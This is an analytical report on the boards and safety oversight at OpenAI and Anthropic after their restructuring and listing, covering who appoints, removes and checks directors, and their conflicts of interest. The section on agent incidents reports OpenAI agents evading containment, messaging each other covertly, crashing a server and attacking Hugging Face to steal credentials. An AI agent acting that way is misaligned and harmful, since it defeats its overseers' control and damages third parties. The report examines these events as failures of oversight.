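OpenAI's directors lost their dispute with Sam Altman in 2023 even though nobody had the legal power to remove them. OpenAI has since changed both the directors and the legal powers. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments from OpenAI. These protect the Foundation's control over safety, but nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee.

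### Who can appoint, remove and overrule

The Foundation holds the company's Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's 2025 memorandum, these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create other shares that can vote on directors.

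Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that this takes a two-thirds shareholder vote and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, it would need the support of about nine-tenths of the other shares, including Microsoft's. If it passed, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Directors are therefore fairly safe from removal by investors, though less so than in 2023.

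The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation. It can halt a release, and under the memorandum a contract is also to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has to approve a risky training run or only the release that follows.

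On safety and security matters, the memorandum bars both the committee's members and the company's directors from considering "the pecuniary interests of stockholders." The Delaware Department of Justice announced the same ban for the directors.

### Who counts as independent

The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment." This wording is broad enough to cover a close friendship, unlike the stock exchanges' bright-line tests. But the company's board applies the test itself, and the Delaware statement also leaves the decision to the board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

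Three of the company's committees, covering audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance, must consist "solely of independent directors". The safety committee's chair must not be a director of the company, but the memorandum sets no independence test for its other members. Altman was one of the four directors leading the committee when the board formed it in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). He had left by the time Zico Kolter became chair that September, but the memorandum itself would not prevent him from returning.

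OpenAI describes all the directors it had at the time of the restructuring, except Altman, as independent. If the two directors since added to the company's board also count as independent, eight of its nine members do. Not For Private Gain lists six of the nine, including Altman, as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Excluding all six would leave three independent directors, two short of a majority.

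The true number is probably between three and eight. Not For Private Gain's list includes directors whose firms only buy OpenAI's products, and one whose start-up builds its own products on OpenAI's models. These ties vary considerably in how much they could influence a director, and the memorandum does not explain which ones the board should accept. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses and to name the directors who meet it.

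### The directors in December 2026

The table lists the Foundation's eleven directors. The information on business ties comes mostly from Not For Private Gain and the OpenAI Report Card, which critics published a year after the restructuring. "None documented" means only that no such tie appears in either source or in OpenAI's announcements.

| Director | Boards | Joined | Ties to Altman | Ties to investors or to companies that deal with OpenAI |
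|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Both | November 2023 | Altman proposed him as a director | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Both | 2015; returned March 2024 | Not applicable | Stakes worth over $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Both | 2018 | His company joined Y Combinator when Altman ran it; he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 | Chief executive of Quora, a major customer; owns shares in Cerebras, a supplier |
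| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Both | March 2024 | None documented | Microsoft's chief executive suggested her in 2023 |
| Nicole Seligman | Both | March 2024 | None documented | None documented |
| Paul Nakasone | Both | June 2024 | None documented | None documented |
| Zico Kolter, chair of the SSC | Foundation; observer at the company | August 2024 | None documented | None documented |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Both | January 2025 | None documented | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
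| David Vélez | Both | July 2026 | None documented | Runs Nubank, a customer; former partner at Sequoia Capital, a shareholder |
| Robin Vince | Both | July 2026 | None documented | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Paul Christiano, member of the SSC | Foundation; observer at the company | September 2026 | Worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Former trustee of Anthropic's trust |

Few of these directors have a documented personal tie to Altman, possibly because friendships are rarely recorded. Business ties are the more visible problem on this board. Altman also had a say in choosing two of his overseers, Taylor and D'Angelo, during the 2023 negotiations over his return.

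OpenAI announced the appointments of Vélez and Vince on 21 July 2026, the day it disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems. Vélez founded Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, and Vince heads BNY, an American bank that looks after other institutions' assets. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interprets the choice as preparation for a stock market listing, possibly in 2027. Taylor said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Neither is known for work on AI safety, but both have run heavily regulated companies, which is useful experience for directors who have to assess risks.

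Not For Private Gain objects that Nubank and BNY are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile both on its website. These ties would probably be acceptable under stock exchange rules. BNY's revenue was about $18.6 billion in 2024, so under the NYSE's 2% limit it could pay OpenAI around $370 million a year without disqualifying Vince as an independent director. Being a customer is also a weaker tie than being a supplier, because OpenAI cannot threaten to stop paying. But a bank that has built its systems around OpenAI's models may want the next model released on schedule.

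Vélez used to be a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, according to a Hong Kong news report, 信報財經新聞's *AI丨OpenAI董事局添兩名金融界巨頭*. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* lists Sequoia among OpenAI's shareholders. His past job does not show that he has any stake in Sequoia's investment today.

### Kolter and Christiano

Kolter and Christiano are the only directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. According to OpenAI, Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies how to make AI models resistant to manipulation. He has a career outside OpenAI and no commercial tie on Not For Private Gain's list, so he has less to lose than most directors by annoying OpenAI's managers.

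Christiano has worked in much of the small field he now helps to oversee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, until 2021. He was later a trustee of Anthropic's trust, which he left in April 2024 to work for the US government's AI Safety Institute.

He kept his government post when he joined OpenAI's board. The OpenAI Foundation describes him in the present tense as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's successor, which tests frontier models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) used the past tense, reporting that he "served" there, and reported that he was joining both boards. But according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The announcement does not mention his time as a trustee at Anthropic.

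In his government role, Christiano will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from judging a company for the government while also overseeing it. His colleagues at the centre may still have to test OpenAI's models, and his recusal does not change how they feel about him.

Fracassi and Tate's measure would count Christiano's past job at OpenAI as a tie to Altman, but the NYSE's rules would not, because he left more than three years ago. In public, at least, he has not been deferential. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety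 practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every lab by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. The memorandum required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had described this as an existing director giving up a seat on the company's board. Instead, it appointed a new director about six weeks before the deadline. Under the terms in Delaware's announcement, the nonprofit needed only two directors who were not on the company's board, and even the Report Card accepts that the appointment met the requirement. If an existing director had also left the company's board, eight people would now sit on both boards instead of nine.

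### Cerebras, Helion and Sierra

The largest documented conflicts of interest are Altman's. During *Musk v. Altman*, lawyers showed the court a list of his investments. The Report Card puts his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. About $1.7 billion of that is in Helion, a nuclear fusion start-up that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Altman has reportedly taken no shares in OpenAI, so much of his known gain from its growth comes through other companies.

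Two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares in Cerebras, but the Report Card does not give their value. It also lists no payments between OpenAI and Sierra, whose chief executive, Taylor, chairs both of OpenAI's boards. Sierra depends on OpenAI's models and is one of its "Frontier Partners", so Taylor has a business reason to stay on good terms with the managers he oversees.

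The Report Card calls these dealings "self-dealing", but the stakes alone do not prove that. OpenAI needs huge amounts of computing power and electricity, and might have chosen Cerebras or approached Helion regardless of who owned them. To show self-dealing, critics would need evidence that a director influenced the terms or that OpenAI paid too much.

OpenAI's main answer to concerns about conflicts of interest is recusal. Altman rejected Musk's claims and testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies in which he had invested, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*. Officials have not been satisfied, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before its expected listing. The House Oversight Committee also asked Altman how OpenAI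 prevents conflicts of interest. The memorandum requires the company to have "robust" conflict policies. OpenAI has not disclosed the details, according to Not For Private Gain, so outsiders cannot check when directors must recuse themselves or who decides.

Recusal works best for a single contract. Altman can recuse himself from negotiating the price of Helion's electricity, but not from every decision about how fast OpenAI should grow, and those decisions largely determine how much electricity it will need. Delaying a model for six months could lower the value of several suppliers at once, even if none of them is on the agenda. D'Angelo was on the safety committee in 2024. If he still is, he could face this problem whenever the committee considers a long delay.

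### The committee's staff and time

The committee gets nearly all its information from the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, the committee oversees the leaders' decisions on recommendations from the internal Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI says the committee also receives regular reports on the testing of new models and meets the safety and security teams. The people who provide this information all work for the company's managers.

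Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors with other jobs. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and in September it still had no chief executive. When a lawyer at the trial asked Taylor whether the Foundation had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research and may not have meant to play down oversight, but the description is odd because the Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model.

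The Foundation could fix the committee's shortage of staff. Under the memorandum, the company must supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore ask for its own engineers and testers. Critics blame the company for the shortage, but the directors share the blame if they have not asked. Nine of them also sit on the board that would receive the request.

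Despite these limits, the committee has used its powers. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that it had met no resistance. His testimony is the best evidence that the committee is more than a formality, and the Boeing directors' record shows that many boards do less. But OpenAI has not revealed which models the committee delayed, for how long or over what risk. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has only asked for delays they could easily accept.

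### The agent incidents and training pauses

In 2026 OpenAI lost control of some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events from the company's disclosures and press reports. In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart during testing began exchanging messages on an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of hacking ability but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

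About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The committee's power to halt a release would not have prevented any of this, because the agents escaped during testing. The committee must also review safety practices in model development, which clearly covers how OpenAI tests its models. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about the message board, the June warning or the server crash. Kolter is entitled to any safety information the company's board receives, but that would not have helped if staff had not told the board either. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

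OpenAI afterwards paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold when the company announced the pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, it argued in *Path to Astra* (2026) for releasing Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Fortune reported on 8 September that the release had begun.

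Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions the committee. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, Сизов (2026) writes that the committee has the final say on releases, including Astra's. The committee presumably allowed that release, but there is no public record of what it asked for first. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them. Christiano joined the committee after Astra's release had begun.

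The rules that the committee was supposed to enforce were also out of date. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework therefore omits the committee's agreed power to halt a release. OpenAI had planned to update it before any model reached the critical level, but Astra reached that level first. OpenAI has promised a revision.

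In late September OpenAI paused training again after more agents reached the internet without permission, then resumed on 1 October. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in an interview summarised by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) that the earlier escapes were accidents from a single period in May and June, when OpenAI used flawed testing procedures that it has since dropped. The company now monitors every training run. These changes and the two pauses suggest that managers were willing to slow down for safety, at least after a public failure. They show little about the committee's role, because OpenAI has not said whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved them or was only told about them.

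Politicians have been less forgiving than Chen. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry and said it was "reckless" of OpenAI not to have done more once researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had removed important details from its published report. California's attorney general, who enforces the memorandum, is also investigating.

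It is disputed whether OpenAI has dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, though this is a common criticism of the company. The Report Card lists the team among four safety teams that OpenAI has dissolved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that the claim comes from a Financial Times report and that OpenAI insists the team still exists. Whether it does matters to the safety committee, which has no testers of its own and needs someone inside the company to find dangers.

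### The dispute over overlapping boards

OpenAI says it has the same people on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument is serious because in 2023 OpenAI's directors misjudged a company that some of them rarely visited. Directors who sit on both boards hear about products, money and staff first-hand. They can also settle a conflict between the mission and the business in one discussion, whereas boards with different members might block each other during an emergency.

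Critics reply that the Foundation's main power is to replace the company's directors, and that people who sit on both boards are unlikely to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that this power would be "effectively meaningless" if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the company. Even honest directors would find it hard to remember which board they were acting for. The memorandum's remedy is annual training on their duties from outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer. The Report Card concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent.

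Not For Private Gain, a critic of the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit with no oversight of safety. It has also marked many of the commitments as met or probably met. It still objects that the commitments matter most in the areas that are hardest for outsiders to observe.

Kolter's and Christiano's positions weaken the case for so much overlap between the Foundation's and the company's boards. Both can attend the company's board meetings without a vote, and Kolter is guaranteed the board's papers. If that is enough to keep the chair of the safety committee informed, it should be enough for other Foundation directors. OpenAI could move three or four more of them off the company's board and still keep them largely informed, though they would lose their votes on ordinary business decisions, where the Foundation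 has no special approval right.

More separation would not remove every conflict. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could make the Foundation favour speed over caution. The Foundation would spend the money on charity, so its directors gain nothing personally, but people who run a charity usually want it to have more to give.

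Kolter and Christiano would need four other votes to win a majority on the Foundation's board, and all the other directors also serve the company. This could matter most if the committee blocked a release that the company badly wanted, because a board can normally change the membership of its own committees. The memorandum requires OpenAI to warn California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, but not before replacing the people on it.

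## Anthropic's trust and board

OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, but its members answer to a board made up mostly of the company's own directors. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot stop a release and do not sit on the company's board, but they can elect and remove four of its seven directors. The co-founders control the votes for the other three. The trust's ability to restrain the founders therefore depends on who the trustees are and who can take their power away.

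### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
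| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which includes electing three directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |

The founders' votes far exceed their financial stake. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a new charitable fund. That implies about 17 billion shares in total, so the seven founders together own roughly 10% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but the Class F share will carry the same votes afterwards. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's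 $42bn chip notes* that two charities that own Anthropic stock have also irrevocably given their votes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share, so any four of them can control it, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders are siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. A founder who quits, sells too many shares or gives the others "cause" can lose membership, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters story. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

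Dividing the vote among Anthropic's seven co-founders is safer than giving it to one person, as SpaceX does with Elon Musk. But the seven would score badly on any measure of social independence from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They left OpenAI together in 2020, and some have known each other for more than a decade. Amodei and his sister Daniela need only two of the other five to win a vote.

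### What changed with the listing

Anthropic's founders had no extra voting power before the listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. In September 2026 the company asked its shareholders to approve giving them that power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

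Investors lost their dedicated board seat when Anthropic listed. Until then, holders of common stock elected two directors, and the venture investors, who held preferred stock, elected one. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had created the investors' seat so that their views would always be directly represented on the board. Class F and Class A holders now elect all three directors together, and the founders have the majority of those votes. The trust kept its four seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can together elect every director.

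Investors can no longer threaten a director's seat, which removes one source of commercial pressure. The trust is also now the only body outside the founders' control that can elect directors.

Anthropic also had to make some disclosures for the listing. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, called the trust opaque because Anthropic had not revealed its rules. Four days later, Anthropic published the prospectus with both the trust agreement and the founders' agreement attached. The article also said the trust could block important decisions. This overstates the trust's formal power, since the prospectus explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

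### Who can amend or end the trust

In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to amend the trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would grow over time.

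Accounts of the third method differ. The Longterm Wiki, a reference site, recorded the threshold as 75% of the voting power until November 2025. An automated check of that entry found that the 75% excluded some stock and was one of two alternatives. The other depended on majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. Fortune (2026), reporting on Fried and Reiter's paper in June, wrote that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. After the prospectus came out, the AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

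Fortune and Mowshowitz may both be right, since Anthropic introduced the founders' and employees' special stock between the two articles. The 75% figure had expired before either article appeared, so it cannot be used to determine the vote needed today. The current rule should be in the trust agreement, which is Exhibit 99.1 to the prospectus.

The founders' share probably gives them a veto over ending the trust, whatever the exact percentage required. If the vote works like an ordinary shareholder vote, everyone else together has only 49.9% and cannot end the trust against the founders' wishes. The founders cannot end it alone either. At a threshold of 75%, for example, they would need about half of the remaining votes.

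Morley and colleagues presented the supermajority rule as a failsafe that protects stockholders from the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, its use is now controlled mainly by the managers whom the trustees are supposed to oversee. The employees would then be the only check on the founders' use of it, and they work for the founders. Rijo reports that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, so they would lose their say as well. Anthropic's staff might be able to get their way by voting, without threatening to leave as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to get Sam Altman back. But many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its stated concern for safety, and they may be harder to win over than investors would have been.

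Some rules protect against an attack on the trust. loops found that under the certificate in force before the listing, nobody could convert the trust's special stock into ordinary shares without the trust's consent, so its opponents would have to change the trust agreement. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose if the stock passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission.

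Enforcing the trustees' own duties is harder. Morley and colleagues wrote that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They did not include people harmed by a model. The company and the stockholders might sue trustees who gave up too much profit, but they have little reason to sue trustees who were too lenient.

### The trustees since 2023

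Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, in consultation with the company. They may not hold equity in Anthropic.

| Trustee | On the trust | Position when appointed | Documented ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism |
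| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former colleague of several founders; once shared a house with Dario Amodei |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND, a research institute | RAND received large grants from Open Philanthropy |
| Kanika Bahl | From 2023; gone by August 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a health charity | Her charity received large grants on GiveWell's recommendation |
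| Zach Robinson | From 2023; gone by August 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | His organisation housed several effective altruism projects |
| Richard Fontaine | Since June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | The think tank has received grants from Open Philanthropy |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank | Became an Anthropic executive |
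| Ben Bernanke | Since July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | None documented |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Physicist at Harvard | None documented |

All five original trustees, like Anthropic's founders, had some link to effective altruism or to organisations that its donors support. Christiano had the closest documented tie. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano were both technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Christiano had also written research papers with Dario Amodei, Olah and Brown. He would fail any of the academic tests of social independence from Anthropic's chief executive, but he met the trust's own standard because he owned no Anthropic shares.

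Shah's tie is more distant, since Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, had moved to Open Philanthropy before Shah worked at GiveWell. Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. The company's early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to AI safety research. Daniela Amodei told WIRED in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

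The founders were choosing people to oversee them from a community in which they already had friends, family and former colleagues. In 2023 few people outside that community had thought much about catastrophic risks from AI, so a board looking for qualified trustees would have found many there. These ties do not show that the first trustees were lenient with the company.

The trust has since moved away from that circle, unlike the invented five-member trust described earlier. Only Shah remains of the original five. Two of the others left over conflicts of interest, Matheny because of RAND's work on AI policy and Christiano because he took a government job, but the trustees chose replacements from outside the circle. The four current trustees are probably more independent of the founders than the first five were.

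They also know less about the technology. Fontaine is a foreign policy specialist, Bernanke is an economist and Stubbs is an astrophysicist, though he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. None of the four has made a career in AI safety research. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called it "maybe quite concerning" if the trust had lost its AI safety experts without replacing them and was electing directors from outside the field. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who quoted that remark in August, agreed that the trust now seemed weak on the danger of losing control of AI. He thought it was strong on foreign policy and economic disruption, and noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the risk of human extinction from AI.

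Trustees cannot own Anthropic shares, but they can lead organisations that hope for gifts from the company's founders. Shah and Fontaine both run nonprofits, which have to raise funds. The founders' pledges and the new charitable fund together cover about 13% of Anthropic's stock, which would be worth almost $200 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's article expected. Anthropic says the fund will donate to philanthropic organisations, and the trustees' own employers would be plausible applicants.

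### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar had been a trustee for about seven months when he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Anthropic says the trust selects directors and advises the company's leadership, and his new job resembled the advisory part. When Cuéllar joined the trust in January, Shah said his background in law and international affairs would be invaluable as the trustees "help Anthropic navigate" the spread of AI through governments. A trustee who gives management good advice will probably look like a better hire than one who spends the year questioning its decisions.

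Anthropic can reasonably defend hiring Cuéllar because he was well qualified for the job before he joined the trust, and he gave up his seat instead of holding both positions. Hiring someone who has studied the company's mission may also give that mission more influence over daily decisions.

The greater concern is the example it sets for other trustees. Trustees aren't allowed to own Anthropic stock, but they have now seen that a trustee can become an executive, and executives can own it. Dario Amodei's pay in 2025 was nearly $18 million, mostly in stock and options. Cuéllar's pay may be much lower, but even a fraction of that would be a larger incentive than most of the ties that stock exchanges prohibit. The exchanges make former employees wait three years before they count as independent directors, but don't make overseers wait before becoming employees.

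His departure also came at a bad time, leaving three of the trust's five seats filled just as the company was preparing to give the founders control of the general vote. Stubbs filled one of the two empty seats in October, but Cuéllar's was still vacant then, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026).

### The directors

The table shows the board in October 2026, shortly before the listing.

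| Director | Elected by | Position and business ties |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Common shareholders; since the listing, Class F and A holders | Chief executive and co-founder |
| Daniela Amodei, chair | The same | President and co-founder |
| Yasmin Razavi | Preferred shareholders, whose seat ended with the listing | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic |
| Reed Hastings, lead independent director | The trust | Co-founder of Netflix; former director of Microsoft and Facebook |
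| Chris Liddell | The trust | Former finance chief of Microsoft; former Trump White House official |
| Vas Narasimhan | The trust | Chief executive of Novartis, a drug company |
| Vacant since May | The trust | Last held by Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent |

A draft prospectus did not name the third director whom the Class F and Class A holders would elect after the listing, so it is unclear whether Razavi kept a seat.

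The directors elected by the trust have few obvious conflicts. Microsoft now sells computing power to Anthropic, but Liddell left Microsoft in 2009 and Hastings left its board in 2012. Anthropic's partners have more influence through their contracts. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and that Broadcom, a chipmaker, has agreed to take up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent on chips. Any director who votes to delay a model may therefore put some of Anthropic's funding at risk as well as its sales.

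Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, after two years on the board. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest. His departure ended the majority of trust-appointed directors that Anthropic had announced less than six weeks earlier, on 14 April. It left the board with three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive broke ties, unless he had a conflict of interest in the matter.

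The seat was still empty on 7 October, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the founders and the investors' representative on anything, including the new share structure. There is no sign that the board ever split along those lines. The founders did not have to weaken the trust, because its own trustees left the seat empty. The trustees could have filled it at any time, and nobody outside has explained why they did not.

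Outsiders struggled to work out how many directors the trust had elected. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention who had elected him, and loops worked it out by elimination. Kingston first reached the same conclusion, then decided it was more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's appointees. The prospectus lists her among the directors elected by shareholders.

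### Committees and the controlled company exemption

Narasimhan and Liddell are the only members of the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board. The trust elected both, and neither works for the company. The stock exchange would not have required such a committee. Neither member is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a company that has to prove its products safe before selling them, which is closer to the committee's work than most executives' experience. As at Boeing, the committee's effectiveness depends much on whether it has sources of information outside management. It also has no third member to settle a disagreement.

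The committee that nominates directors is more troubling because it includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Anthropic put her on it under an exemption for controlled companies. Anthropic qualifies as one because a single holder, the trust, can elect most of its directors (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). The independent trust is therefore the legal reason a manager may help choose the board. Shivdasani and Yermack found that companies appointed fewer independent directors when the chief executive took part in the choice, and Daniela Amodei is the chief executive's sister.

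Her seat may change little in practice, because the trust chooses four directors whatever the committee proposes, and the founders can decide the other three by voting. But nominating committees often also recommend who should serve on a board's other committees, including the one for safety, and an independent committee would make a difference there.

### What the trust is known to have done

The trust's main recorded actions are its appointments. It elected its first director, Kreps, in May 2024 and its second, Hastings, in May 2025, so for most of its first two years it had at most one director on the board. It added Liddell in February 2026 and Narasimhan in April. Anthropic had promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust reached a majority more than a year before that deadline but held it only briefly.

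Less is known about the trust's influence on models. An Anthropic employee has written that the company consults the trustees on changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to the employee, the company also sends the trustees its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. This gives them a chance to object before the release. OpenAI's directors did not have that chance with ChatGPT, which they learned about from social media. But Anthropic's own staff write the reports, and the trustees can only advise.

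Anthropic has sometimes held back products. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and, according to the prospectus, chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety. Reuters' account of those decisions, as reprinted by Ya Libnan, does not mention the trustees. They may have pressed for the decisions in private, or agreed with managers who had already made them. Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a delay became public only because Elon Musk took OpenAI to court, and Anthropic has had no comparable trial over its governance.

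The trustees have one regular chance to speak publicly, in a report that Anthropic itself publishes and intends to release every year. The *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) has a foreword by Daniela Amodei and ends with a commentary by the trust.

### Anthropic's case and its critics

In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. It included the failsafe because a company that locks in an untested arrangement may be unable to correct a mistake. Anthropic expected the board to make the important decisions and the trustees to ensure that most directors had a reason to weigh the public's interests.

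The company justifies the founders' votes by calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This argument has some merit, because without the Class F share, public investors could have elected three directors and pressed the company for faster growth. The founders have accepted that their control could lead to decisions that lower the share price, and they warned buyers of this in the prospectus. However, the argument depends on the founders staying cautious, and part of the trust's purpose is to protect against the possibility that they do not.

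Stein-Perlman argued earlier that the trust might be powerless, because stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent and Anthropic would not reveal how many votes they needed. Publishing the agreement resolves his complaint about secrecy, but his concern that the trust might be powerless is arguably stronger now that the founders hold a majority of the general vote.

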